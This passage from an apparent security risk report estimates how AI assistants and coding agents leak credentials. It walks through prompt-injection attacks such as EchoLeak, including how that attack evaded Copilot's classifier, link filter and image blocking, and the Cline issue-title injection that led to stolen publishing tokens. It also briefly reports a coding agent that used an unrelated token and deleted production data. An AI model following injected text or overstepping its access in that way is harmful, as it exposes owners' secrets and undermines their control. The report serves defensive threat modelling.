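Sonnet 5's 30.66% combines results for two kinds of attacker goal. Adaptive attacks succeeded on 40.57% of tasks when the attacker only needed to change the agent's answer, and on 7.90% when the agent had to change something in an application. For GPT-5.5 the rates were 81.43% and 28.52%. Most of the tasks had answer-only goals, so the overall figure is closer to the answer-only rate.

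For someone worried about a stolen password, 7.90% is usually the more relevant rate, because the thief needs the agent to pass the password on, for example by sending an email or submitting a form. The agent's answer alone can leak the password if a stranger can read it, as when the agent posts replies on a public forum. The user may not notice either kind of attack. With the detector in place on Flash-Lite, the agent also finished the user's own task in 182 of 194 successful attacks that changed an application.

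In a separate test with fixed injections, Chen and colleagues asked models to classify pages and then, in a new session, to carry out tasks on them. Of the newest models in the study, GPT-6 Astra both flagged an injection and followed it on 1.59% of pages, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so on 15.83%. These figures are not theft rates, because the judge counted any movement towards the injected instruction, such as adopting a requested tone, whereas the adaptive test counted only attacks that achieved the attacker's full goal. The results show that a model can recognise an attack when asked to look for one and still follow it while working.

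Attacks may be easier when the goal resembles the user's request. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants a workshop announcement written from planning notes, without any private contact details. An attacker could inject an instruction into the notes to print an unrelated word, to write an otherwise ordinary announcement with the wrong starting time, or to write one that includes the organiser's private phone number. The paper calls the last two near-target attacks.

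To test them, the researchers took a correct answer or action for each task and had a language model propose similar but wrong or harmful outcomes, along with an instruction to produce each one. They checked the proposals with automated tests and had people audit a sample. They then tested each model on three fixed instructions of each kind and three with unrelated goals from existing benchmarks. The tasks included document work and two sets of simulated agent tasks, AgentDojo (areas such as banking and office work) and AgentDyn (shopping, code hosting and daily life).

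The table shows the share of cases in which at least one of the three attempts succeeded.

| | Unrelated goal | Similar but wrong result | Similar but harmful result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, documents | 2.4% | 19.2% | 4.1% |
| Opus 5, AgentDojo | 1.5% | 7.5% | 2.8% |
| Opus 5, AgentDyn | 0.0% | 16.5% | 4.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, documents | 0.4% | 33.0% | 13.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, AgentDojo | 2.3% | 32.4% | 5.7% |
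| GPT-5.6 Sol, AgentDyn | 2.1% | 32.0% | 14.7% |

On documents, GPT-5.6 Sol looks safer than Opus 5 when the attacker's goal is unrelated to the task, but much less safe when the goal resembles the task. The comparison is imperfect because Gong and colleagues turned reasoning off for GPT-5.6 Sol and set it to low for Opus 5.

The large increases are mainly for wrong results, such as a payment scheduled for the wrong day. These matter to someone who relies on the assistant's work but are weak evidence about stolen secrets. The harmful results are more relevant because they include private disclosures, but they also include dangerous advice and deleted files. Against Opus 5, attacks seeking harmful results succeeded only slightly more often than attacks with unrelated goals. In the agent tests, a near-target attack counted as successful as soon as the agent made the specified tool call, while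 an attack with an unrelated goal had to produce the intended change in the simulated environment. This difference in scoring may explain some of the gap in those tests.

Gong and colleagues acknowledge they have not shown that an attacker with a predetermined goal succeeds more often by disguising it as part of the task. An attacker who wants a particular password may be unable to make the request look ordinary, but one who wants a confidential contract might only need to change the recipient of an email the assistant was already going to send. An owner should therefore consider which secrets the assistant handles in its normal work, because a low rate of successful attacks with unrelated goals is weak evidence that those secrets are safe.

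### Choosing a figure for a risk estimate

A measured rate belongs in a risk estimate if the test used the same surface and safeguards as the deployment, an adaptive attacker, and an attack goal that matches the loss the owner fears. The model version should also be the same, since Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 differ.

Suppose someone uses Opus 5 in a browser that is logged in to their email, with auto mode off, and worries that a web page will get the agent to forward private messages. The best available estimate is 3.70% per attempt, measured in the browser without safeguards. It is probably too high because this user's browser still has probes, but Anthropic has published nothing closer. It also covers a range of harmful goals, so the rate for forwarded messages could be higher or lower. The 0.2% from the Gray Swan benchmark is a worse fit because it comes from fixed attacks across a mixture of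 surfaces, and the 0% from the browser test requires auto mode. If the user turns auto mode on, the estimate can fall considerably, though not to zero.

The unit of the failure rate must also match the threat. If many strangers each plant one hostile text, the owner should multiply the rate per attempt by the number of texts the agent is likely to read. If one attacker keeps trying against the same assistant, the share of scenarios broken within a stated number of attempts is more informative. For Opus 5 in the browser without safeguards, 11 of 129 scenarios (8.5%) were broken within 10 attempts. Assuming that each attempt independently had a 3.70% chance of success would give 31%.

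Often no published figure will meet all the conditions. The owner should then use the least favourable result from the same surface, and should not assume that a safeguard has the same effect there as on another surface. For example, applying auto mode's reduction in the browser to the desktop result for Opus 4.8 would lower it from 7.14% to about 0.02%, but Anthropic measured 5.11% with the probes it tested on the desktop.

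## A company assistant that reads mail from outsiders

Fiu had one owner and one file of secrets, but a company's assistant reads the mail and documents of many employees. An outsider who gets an instruction into one mailbox may therefore reach material that belongs to the whole firm. In January 2025, Aim Security found such a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot and named it EchoLeak.

### How one email could reach internal files

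Copilot answers employees' questions about their work. For each question, it searches the employee's mailbox, chats and accessible documents, then adds the most relevant passages to the model's context, which can therefore include text from a stranger's email.

*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), the discoverers' report, describes an attack on Copilot. An outsider sends an employee one email, from any address. Later the employee asks Copilot about a topic that the email appears to cover. Copilot retrieves the email alongside internal files and follows the instructions in it, writing the most sensitive information in its context into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's app loads the image automatically, which sends the information to the attacker. The attack is called zero-click because the victim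 does not have to click on anything.

Aim Labs got past several of Microsoft's defences. A classifier screened incoming content for injections, but the email was worded like a request to a human colleague and never mentioned AI. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers but missed one way of writing them. The app blocked images from unknown websites but allowed requests to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address. The email also told Copilot not to mention it as a source. *EchoLeak*, an academic case study (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), reports that the employee would have seen nothing more suspicious than a broken image.

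The attack still depended on Copilot retrieving the email. Aim Labs made this more likely by writing a long message that covered many routine office topics. Ravia gives no success rate or number of attempts, so EchoLeak shows that theft was possible but not how often such an email would have worked.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case in which prompt injection caused concrete data theft from an AI product in real use. Willison (2025), in a blog post about Ravia's report, calls it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Willison is right that the basic method was not new. Aim Labs added a no-click attack on a widely used product, with few limits on what an attacker could take. The only reported theft is Aim Labs' own demonstration.

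### Ratings, repairs and harm

Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished fixing it on its own servers in May. The public announcement came on 11 June, under the catalogue number CVE-2025-32711. exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of Microsoft's advisory, states that customers did not have to do anything.

Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 (critical) on the standard severity scale, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 (high). GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a public vulnerability record, shows that both judged that an attacker could exploit it over the internet with little difficulty, without an account or any help from the victim. Microsoft's rating also counted damage beyond Copilot itself and a limited ability to alter data, which the database's rating did not.

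Neither score estimates how likely an attack is. The record also includes an automated forecast, which in November 2026 put the chance of exploitation within 30 days at about 7.2%. Microsoft had fixed the flaw 18 months earlier, so the forecast is a poor guide to any customer's risk. A company therefore cannot use the scores or the forecast as its p.

The advisory lists the flaw as not exploited, and Aim Labs' Q&A page, *EchoLeak*, says Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected. Aim Labs does not explain how Microsoft checked. A customer would have had trouble checking independently, because the attack sent stolen data through a Microsoft address that the company's network already trusted. *ShadowLeak*, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, could have been even harder to detect. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026),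 the data left from OpenAI's servers, so the theft might not have appeared in the victim company's monitoring.

Aim Labs has given two answers on whether customers could have protected themselves. Ravia writes that, to the team's knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack, but Aim Labs states on its question-and-answer page that companies can configure Copilot to ignore external emails. Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft's patches reportedly introduced such options, so the two answers may describe the product before and after the patches. A company that uses such a setting blocks this route but loses Copilot's help with mail from customers and suppliers.

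### Similar flaws in 2026

Similar attacks still worked after the repair. In December 2026 the same research team, now called Cato AI Labs, published three more zero-click attacks on Copilot under the name ReLeak. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reports that each began with an email the victim did not need to open. The data could leave through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code. Microsoft fixed the three routes between 17 September and 15 November, and Cato knew of no cases where they had been used against real victims.

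Two other attacks required one click from the user. In June the security company Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, in which a link to a genuine microsoft.com address could expose an employee's emails, calendar and files. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) notes that Microsoft called the flaw critical but scored it only 6.5 out of 10. In August Varonis published RovoBlast, an attack on Rovo, the assistant in Atlassian's workplace software. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* reports that a crafted link could make Rovo collect internal data and use its own research tool to post that data on the web. In the activity log, this would have looked like ordinary research.

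Researchers found all of these flaws, and the vendors repaired them. But a company that adopted Copilot after the EchoLeak repair was still exposed to flaws that nobody had reported yet. A reasonable threat model therefore assumes that another working attack route exists at any given time, and that the first person to find it may not be a researcher.

### How a company differs from a hobbyist

| | Hobbyist's inbox | Company assistant |
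|---|---|---|
| Value of the data | A few keys and private messages | Contracts, staff records, customer data and business plans |
| People exposed | The owner and their correspondents | Employees, customers and partners, often in thousands |
| Who can send content in | Anyone who has the address | Anyone who has any employee's address |
| What the attacker knows | Usually little about the setup | The product, its public documentation and often the company's structure |
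| When the owner notices a leak | Perhaps on checking sent mail or a bill | Perhaps only when the data appears elsewhere |
| Whether the owner can undo it | Yes for keys, no for private messages | Yes for keys, no for client files and plans |

A company that buys a standard product reveals much of what Irarrázaval told Fiu's attackers. In Reddy and Gujral's threat model, the attacker cannot query the victim's Copilot and can only send content in, but anyone with a subscription can practice the attack on a test account.

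An attacker also gets more attempts when a company has more employees. Suppose an email has a 0.05% chance of success (the upper bound from Fiu's contest) and 5,000 employees' assistants each retrieve a copy. The chance of at least one leak would be about 92% if the attempts were independent.

Outcomes in different mailboxes would be correlated, because every assistant runs the same software with the same defences. An email that gets past the filters in one mailbox will probably get past them in many others, while one that the classifier recognises may fail everywhere. The same applies across companies. Reddy and Gujral report that more than 10,000 businesses had integrated Copilot by mid-2024. A criminal with EchoLeak in early 2025 could have attacked many of them before Microsoft finished fixing it, and a low average success rate over several years would not have protected them during those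 months.

### When an attack pays

A thief who wants money will compare the expected return with the cost. If p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, V is what the secret is worth to the thief and c is the cost of an attempt, the attack pays while

p × V > c

The break-even success rate is therefore c/V. At a cost of $0.10 per attempt, attacks on a $1,000 secret lose money on average if fewer than 1 in 10,000 succeed. For a $1 million secret, the threshold is 1 in 10 million.

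| Value to the thief | Break-even rate at $0.10 per attempt | Break-even rate at half a cent |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 4,000 |
| $1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| $1 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 200 million |

Irarrázaval's $1,000 contest did not rule out a success rate of 0.05%. At that rate, an email aimed at a $1,000 secret would return $0.50 on average, five times its cost. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is below 1 in 10 million would take about 30 million failed attempts in a row. A company can make attacks less attractive by choosing a robust model, but it has no practical way to show that an attack on a very valuable secret would lose money.

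The simple condition leaves out the cost of finding a working attack. Suppose this takes $50,000 of skilled labour, and the finished email has a 1% chance of stealing something worth $1,000. One email would return $10 on average, so nobody would develop the attack for one small company. But if 10,000 companies use the same product, sending one email to each would return about $100,000 and cost $1,000, leaving a profit of $49,000 after development costs. A small firm with modest secrets can become a worthwhile target because thousands of others use the same assistant.

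V also differs from the loss given success. A client's medical file might sell for a few dollars but expose the company that leaked it to a lawsuit. The two values are closer if the thief threatens to publish the data, since the company may pay to avoid the larger loss. Ravia lists extortion among the possible uses of EchoLeak, so a low resale price is weak evidence that nobody will try to steal the data.

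### Attackers the condition does not describe

Some people will attack even when it loses them money. The researchers who found EchoLeak and ReLeak did not profit from selling stolen files, although a security company gains publicity and customers from a discovery. Vandals may only want to cause damage. Some of the injections that Google found on public web pages told agents to delete all the files on the user's computer, which earns the attacker nothing. A spy may want one company's negotiating position or the names of its sources, and the agency that employs the spy does not need to recover the cost.

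The condition can also predict attacks that do not happen, because criminals have other options. *Notes from Underground*, an analysis by the email security company Proofpoint, suggests that tricking people still works so well that few criminals have switched to attacking AI systems. An injection with a positive expected return may be less profitable than a phishing email that takes the same amount of time. If companies get better at stopping phishing, or give their assistants more access, injection could become the better choice even if p stays the same.

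Automation lowers c. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans* (2026) reports that one reseller offered a GLM model for $0.053 per million input tokens, compared with $1.12 from the official service. If a criminal's model reads 100,000 tokens while researching a recipient and revising an email, the input costs about 11 cents at the official price and half a cent from the reseller. This twentyfold fall lowers the break-even rate by the same factor.

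Some criminals run models on stolen API keys, so the keys' owners pay for the usage. An AI provider key with no spending cap is therefore worth stealing even if it gives no access to private data. The same article describes MONST3R-AI, a hacking tool whose buyers enter stolen keys, set a budget and list targets. Its seller claimed 1,072 findings on 199 computers, but Bitsight, the security company that found the advertisement, could not verify this.

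### Criminal interest in injection

By 2026 criminals were building and selling tools for prompt injection. Proofpoint found advertisements on underground forums for programs that generate hostile emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages, with subscriptions starting at about $150 a month. At that price, 1,500 messages a month cost 10 cents each, and 100,000 cost 0.15 cents each. Calendar invitations are well suited to attacking a company assistant because they can appear in the victim's calendar before the victim accepts them.

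Proofpoint calls these methods experimental and doubts that some of them work. In one PDF, the hidden instruction was somewhere an agent might never process it. Proofpoint had not yet seen email injection used regularly or on a large scale.

Injections on public websites are easier to count. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that Google searched an archive of the public web and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. The search left out social media and could not cover private email, which is how outsiders reached Copilot. Neither Google nor the security company Forcepoint, which ran its own search, found sophisticated coordinated campaigns. However, Forcepoint found the same templates on several sites, which suggests that some injection authors share tools.

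These injections have varied goals. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes one from Forcepoint's collection that asked for an API key and another with full instructions for a $5,000 PayPal payment. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* covers websites that asked agents for only $1 to $5, perhaps to stay within the agents' spending limits. The security company Zscaler tested one site's instructions on 26 models, and four paid. The attacker's wallet had received payments, but none for the amount the site requested, so there is no sign that the scheme had earned anything.

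Bitsight found that mentions of AI agents, indirect prompt injection and the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, rose 67% across 16 criminal forums between February and August 2026. The figure combines all three topics and counts conversations, so it doesn't measure how much injection itself increased. Most of this evidence also comes from companies that sell protection. Still, the advertisements and live websites are good evidence that criminals are preparing these attacks, though none of these sources documents a company losing files to one. A company choosing an assistant in late 2026 should expect some hostile messages and would be unwise to assume that the number will stay low.

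### Who to assume at each level of value

The owner cannot use expected profit to model a spy, so they also need an estimate of what different attackers can do. The RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) defines five levels of attacker for companies that need to protect the weights of advanced AI models, which are the numbers a model learns in training. The report also estimates which of 38 types of attack each kind of attacker could carry out, according to a summary of the same name by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

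The examples in the last column are this report's judgement about which secrets would attract each attacker. RAND did not assign the levels to mailboxes or passwords.

| Level | Attacker | Secrets that make this attacker plausible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | A hobbyist's capped API key |
| 2 | Professionals looking for opportunities | Login codes, payment access or a small firm's client files |
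| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | A large company's customer database or unpublished accounts |
| 4 | Leading state agencies and similar institutions in standard operations | Defence contracts, valuable industrial designs or a dissident's contacts |
| 5 | The most capable of those institutions in top-priority operations | A few secrets of great military or strategic importance |

A more valuable secret attracts stronger attackers as well as the weaker ones, so a defence contractor still receives the mass-produced emails that a hobbyist does. Ranking secrets by resale price alone can also put one at the wrong level. A dissident's address book may have almost no resale value, but a government might spend heavily to get it.

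The levels don't transfer perfectly because the assets differ. Model weights are very large files, so a defender may notice or slow down their removal. A password fits in a single web address, so a thief can take it in one request. RAND's later *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies the five levels to research ideas, which someone can give away in a short conversation, and includes a new list of 44 attack routes for them. Company assistants would also need their own list.

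Insiders also have an easier task here than the table suggests. An employee can question the assistant directly, without getting an email past a classifier, and may find documents that the company never meant to share with them. Protection against outside mail doesn't prevent this, so the company also has to limit what the assistant can retrieve for each employee.

The boundary between levels 1 and 2 is also becoming less clear, since an amateur can now rent a professional's tools for $150 a month. A company whose secrets are worth thousands of dollars should therefore plan for competent attacks even if it expects only amateurs. At levels 4 and 5, the owner has very little data to plan with, because none of the public tests described so far gave attackers the time or money of a state agency.

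## Coding agents that can read production credentials

A coding agent runs commands on a developer's computer or a company's servers, often close to the credentials for live systems. An outsider can try to get those credentials with hostile text (prompt injection), as in the Copilot attacks. The agent can also expose them during ordinary work, and thieves can copy them from the company that runs the model. A threat model that covers only prompt injection omits the other two risks. It may also underestimate the damage from a successful injection, because one credential often gives access to others.

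### How an issue title could reach Cline's release keys

Cline is an open-source coding agent with about five million installs. On 21 December 2025 its developers set up a separate agent to sort incoming issues, the bug reports and requests that anyone with a GitHub account can post. Each new issue started the agent, which used Claude Opus 4.5, on a temporary server where it could run any command.

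*Clinejection*, by the security researcher Adnan Khan (2026), describes how a stranger could manipulate a coding agent through the title of an issue. Cline's program pasted each issue's title directly into the agent's instructions, and Khan wrote a title that led the agent to install a package under an attacker's control. Installing a package can run code inside it, so the attacker's program could start before the model could inspect it. The agent complied in every attempt Khan made on his own copy of the project, though he does not give the number of attempts.

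The public competition's 0.5% attack success rate for the same model is an average over mostly weak attacks, while Khan repeated one that worked. Coding agents also routinely install packages, and Cline had put the stranger's words where the developer's would normally appear. Using 0.5% as the success rate for this agent would have greatly understated the risk.

Saoud Rizwan (2026) explains in *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account of the incident, that the agent could read the project's code and write to issues but could not change the code. Khan found only one secret directly within reach on the temporary server, the API key that paid for the agent's use of Claude. But the server shared a cache with the job that published a test version of Cline every night. Automated jobs keep files in a cache so that they do not have to download them again. An attacker could push the genuine files out of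 the cache and replace them with altered ones.

| What the attacker has | What it leads to |
|---|---|
| A GitHub account | An issue that the agent reads |
| Commands on the agent's server | The Claude API key and the shared cache |
| Altered files in the cache | Commands inside the nightly publishing job |
| Commands inside the publishing job | Three tokens for publishing Cline |
| A publishing token | An official release on developers' computers |

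The nightly job's tokens could also publish the official version. The VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX, two stores for editor extensions, tie each token to a publisher rather than a single extension. On npm, the registry that distributes Cline's command-line version, the nightly and official releases belonged to the same package.

A list of the agent's permissions would not have revealed this path. The path also depended on a change GitHub made in November 2025, when it started clearing old cache entries as soon as a project exceeded its storage limit instead of once a day. This allowed an attacker to replace the files within minutes.

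### What happened to Cline's users

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and contacted Cline several more times without a useful reply. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes. By then the flaw had existed for 50 days, and someone else had probably used it. Several nightly publishing jobs had failed between 31 January and 3 February in a way that matched Khan's tool for altering caches.

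Cline then replaced its publishing tokens, but its staff deleted the wrong npm token. They thought they had finished because the management page showed no active tokens. On 10 February an anonymous person emailed Khan to say they had working credentials for Cline. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied that it had revoked every old token. A week later, at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time, someone used the old token that was still active to publish an unauthorised version. It installed OpenClaw, the program behind Fiu, on the computers of people who updated. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later.

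Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* cites the security company StepSecurity's estimate of roughly 4,000 downloads. Nobody has published a count of affected machines. It could be well below 4,000, since one computer can download a package more than once and automated scanners also download new releases. Microsoft saw only a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day.

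The damage was slight. OpenClaw is legitimate software, and the update installed it without starting the background service it needs to act. Henrik Plate of Endor Labs, a security company, told The Hacker News (2026) that he considered the overall impact low. Rizwan writes that nobody stole user data. But the intruder chose what the update would install. Coding tools run with their users' permissions and can often read their keys and source code, so the same token could have delivered a program that stole credentials from thousands of developers. A company that used the observed damage as its loss given success would be assuming that the next intruder will do no more harm than this one did.

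The intruder probably got in through the issue-sorting agent. Khan calls this the most obvious path but says the starting point is unclear. The newsletter *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* claims more confidently that the intruder found Khan's proof of concept before he announced it and used prompt injection to steal the token. Rizwan explains the flaw and the later misuse of the token, but gives no direct evidence that the flaw led to the misuse.

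Rizwan concludes that giving an agent a shell while it reads strangers' text is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". David C recommends making this assumption about any confusable deputy. If Cline's developers had made it in December, they would probably have noticed that the agent did not need a shell to label bug reports.

Attackers can also use a coding agent without tricking it. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* describes malware that, once on a developer's computer, looked for an installed coding agent and prompted it to list the files likely to contain secrets. The instruction arrived the way a user's request would, not through a web page or email that the model could treat as untrusted. The model might refuse the request as suspicious, but a developer clearing out old passwords could reasonably ask for the same list.

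### Leaks during ordinary work

No attacker was involved in the case of the assistant that collected a computer's environment variables because a configuration file was missing, or in a longer series of leaks that NordLayer reported. Udinmwen describes a coding assistant that read entire configuration files in ten sessions and exposed production passwords and HR tokens. The assistant may have needed only one setting from such a file, but coding agents usually rely on a model run by another company, so every line they read leaves the computer in the next prompt.

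Ten leaks of this kind are not independent events. An agent often starts a session with no memory of the last one, so the same file and the same task are likely to produce the same mistake. If the company had changed its passwords after the first session but nothing else, the second session could have exposed the new ones.

NordLayer sells a monitoring product called AI Scout, so it benefits if companies think such leaks are common. There is no count of the sessions in which assistants read files without exposing anything. According to Udinmwen's headline, the assistant admitted the leak, but an admission is weak evidence by itself because models can give false explanations of what they did. A record of the files opened and the data sent would be more convincing.

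NHI Mgmt Group, which writes about credentials used by software, describes a more destructive accident. A coding agent ran into a credential error, searched its workspace for another token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. The token gave far more access than the task required, and the agent used it in a way that deleted production data and backups. The account doesn't name the company, so it is hard to check. As in the case of the missing configuration file, the agent met an obstacle and searched more widely for a way around it, which is useful behavior when the obstacle is a broken test.

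Public code gives a better idea of how often secrets leak. Endor Labs cites *State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, in which the security company GitGuardian found a leaked secret in 3.2% of commits (saved sets of changes to a project) made with Claude Code, compared with a baseline of 1.5%.

The agent may not be responsible for the whole difference. Developers were not randomly assigned to Claude Code, and those who use it may be less experienced or work on projects that connect to more services. GitGuardian also sells software that finds leaked secrets. Even so, 1.5% is a high rate for an accident that needs no attacker. It applies to every commit, whereas an attack success rate applies only to hostile inputs, which are much rarer than commits.

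### Secrets copied at the AI provider

A password that an agent accidentally sends to its model provider does no harm if the provider keeps it confidential. The Dragos study, led by the company's chief research officer, HD Moore, tested whether providers do. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports breaches at three providers and finds that some providers ignored customers' privacy settings.

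Each of the nearly two million prompts contained canary tokens, fake secrets that alert their owner when someone uses them. According to Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap*, these were a web address used only once, a false login, and a working key to an empty Amazon cloud account. UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains* reports that Moore sent each secret in a single request to a single provider, so if anyone used one, he knew which request it came from. He also sent identical requests to the same model through different resellers, and could tell from the secrets people used which resellers had passed them on.

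The earliest breach began in mid-July, and the three providers learned of the intrusions only when Dragos told them. The thieves who took about 200 Amazon keys stole them in the second half of October and made tens of thousands of requests with them. They searched cloud storage and the services where Amazon's customers keep other passwords and keys. They also tried to start AI models at the account owner's expense, and to create their own accounts so they would still have access if the owner revoked the stolen key.

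For some of the stolen requests, the provider had returned an error before the model ran. Moore infers from this that the thieves were copying data where requests entered the provider's systems.

Resellers were a separate problem because some could read and keep customers' prompts with standard logging features, without breaking into anything, Cybernews reports. Many customers choose a setting called Zero Data Retention, which is supposed to stop a provider from storing their prompts. Moore warns that such a setting "only binds the first hop", so it may have no effect once the provider forwards the request. Systems at one Chinese AI laboratory visited the secret web addresses from more than half of the requests sent to its models, and from about two-thirds of those marked for no data collection or zero retention. Visiting an address is less serious than using a stolen key, but it shows that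 the text had gone somewhere the customer had tried to rule out.

OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) describes how the company, a large intermediary that forwards requests to many providers, responded to the incidents. It removed three providers, withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 services, some as a precaution, and notified customers who might be affected. It found no breach of its own systems. OpenRouter did not name the three providers, but it linked to notices from Together AI, Phala and Novita. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* names those companies as the ones removed, while Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* notes that nobody has confirmed this.

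A supplier breach can start with an accident by a coding agent. According to ENTER.CO's account of Together AI's explanation, an AI coding agent exposed a credential for one of the company's code repositories, and an outsider used it to download stored prompts from June and July. If those prompts contained passwords, the mistake exposed the passwords of customers who had never used the agent.

### Why the study does not give a leak rate

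Dividing 200 stolen keys by two million prompts gives an average of 0.01%, or one in 10,000. The risk to any given prompt could be much higher or lower, because the thefts were concentrated at particular providers during particular weeks. A customer of a breached provider might have lost nearly every key it sent in that period, while a customer elsewhere might have lost none. The average also depends on how many prompts Moore chose to send along each route, and other customers' traffic will have a different mix.

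The true number of copied secrets could be much higher than the number of alerts, because a canary token reveals a theft only if the thief uses it. Someone who copied two million prompts and tried 200 keys would look the same in this study as someone who copied only 200. Thieves may also have recognised some of the tokens as bait or kept them for later. Network Security Magazine reports that people were still using the planted keys and links in November.

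The three breaches do not give a rate per provider either, because that would require the number of providers tested, weighted by market share. Moore's team mapped about 2,000 routes between customers and models, but many routes can pass through one company, and hundreds included a system that the team could not identify. *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* rightly cautions that the study does not show that every AI provider discloses conversations. A company that buys directly from a large developer may face a much lower risk than one that uses the cheapest route.

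The study is strong evidence that this kind of theft happens and can go on for months before the provider notices. It also shows that thieves may act within hours, so a monthly review of key usage would come too late.

### How one credential leads to others

The thieves in Moore's study searched the Amazon accounts for more passwords, and the intruder at Cline probably reached the npm token through a server that did not contain it. The loss from a stolen credential therefore includes whatever its permissions allow the thief to reach next. If L₀ is the damage from the credential itself, the expected loss given success is

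L = L₀ + q₁L₁ + q₂L₂ + ...

Here L₁ is the additional damage from a further credential, and q₁ is the chance that the thief obtains and uses it before the owner intervenes. Each further credential adds a term.

Suppose a thief with the key to a build server can run up $500 of computing costs. The thief also has a 20% chance of finding a publishing token on the server, and a malicious release would cost the company $5 million. The expected loss is $500 + 0.2 × $5,000,000, or $1,000,500, which is about 2,000 times the computing costs alone. For the same acceptable yearly loss, the company can therefore tolerate an attack success rate only about one two-thousandth as high.

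Stolen credentials are often much more powerful than this. IT Pro's *Researchers warn thousands of active AWS access keys are publicly exposed* (2026) reports that Truffle Security, a company that searches for leaked secrets, retested 10,616 Amazon keys that had appeared in public places such as code histories and datasets, and 88% still worked. Of the working keys, about 8% gave full control or administrator rights: 526 were root keys, which control an entire account, and 242 belonged to users with full administrator rights. If one such key controls the account that holds a company's databases, backups and other passwords, q is close to 1 for all of them.

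The chance q also depends on how long the thief has. A developer can revoke a key in a minute, but the owners in Truffle Security's data mostly had not done so. Among the users whose other keys the company could list, only 13.7% had a newer key alongside the leaked one. Amazon had detected and restricted 929 users' keys, and at least 112 of those owners had apparently ignored the warning for three years or more. The 88% probably overstates how long a typical leaked key survives, because the sample excludes keys revoked before the scanners first found them. Cline's owners acted quickly but still left the stolen token working for eight days, so an owner who replaces a key needs to test that the old one no longer works.

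### The failure rate of the whole system

A company with 50 developers who each start four agent sessions a day, 250 days a year, runs 50,000 sessions a year. If the agent accidentally sends a live production credential to the model provider in one session in 10,000, the company should expect five exposures a year. If each exposed credential has a 2% chance of reaching a thief who uses it, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one of the five is misused is 1 - 0.98^5, or about 10%. Both rates are assumptions, since none of the studies measured them.

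Assume also that 100 hostile texts reach the agents in a year. At the 0.56% success rate that Anthropic measured for Opus 5 in coding, the company should expect 0.56 successful injections a year, compared with 0.1 misused accidental leaks. Injection is the larger problem here, so choosing a more robust model is worthwhile. But if the company accepts no more than a 1% chance per year of a stolen production credential, even a model that resisted every injection would leave it with a 10% chance from accidental leaks.

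The independence assumption may somewhat overstate the risk. If all five credentials went to the same provider, and a breach there would expose either all of them or none, the chance of misuse would be 2%, still twice the limit. To get below the limit, the company has to reduce the number of live credentials that reach a prompt, choose a provider less likely to lose them, or use credentials that expire before a thief can do much with them.

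## How aviation, industrial safety and identity checks set failure limits

The 1% yearly limit for the company with 50 developers was arbitrary. Aircraft regulators, industrial engineers and the US government all set limits for real systems based on the harm a failure could do. The rules for aircraft and factories mostly deal with parts that break by chance, whereas an attacker looks for the input that makes an assistant fail. Password rules are a closer precedent because they limit how often an attack may succeed.

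### Aircraft

*System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration for makers of large aircraft, sorts failures into five classes by their effects. Failures with worse effects must be less likely.

| Class | Typical effects | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience, such as a broken entertainment system | No limit |
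| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Physical distress to passengers, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

The one-in-a-billion limit goes back to the certification of Concorde. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They therefore wanted all system failures together to cause less than one severe accident in 10 million hours. They assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share, or one in a billion hours. A company with a 1% yearly limit would similarly have to divide it among prompt injection, accidental leaks and breaches at the provider,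 so that prompt injection does not use up the allowance for the other two.

Besides meeting the numerical failure limit, aircraft manufacturers must assume that any single part will fail during a flight, however reliable it is, and make sure that the result is not catastrophic. The FAA counts several failures as one unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. Two pumps that depend on the same power supply may therefore count as one layer of protection.

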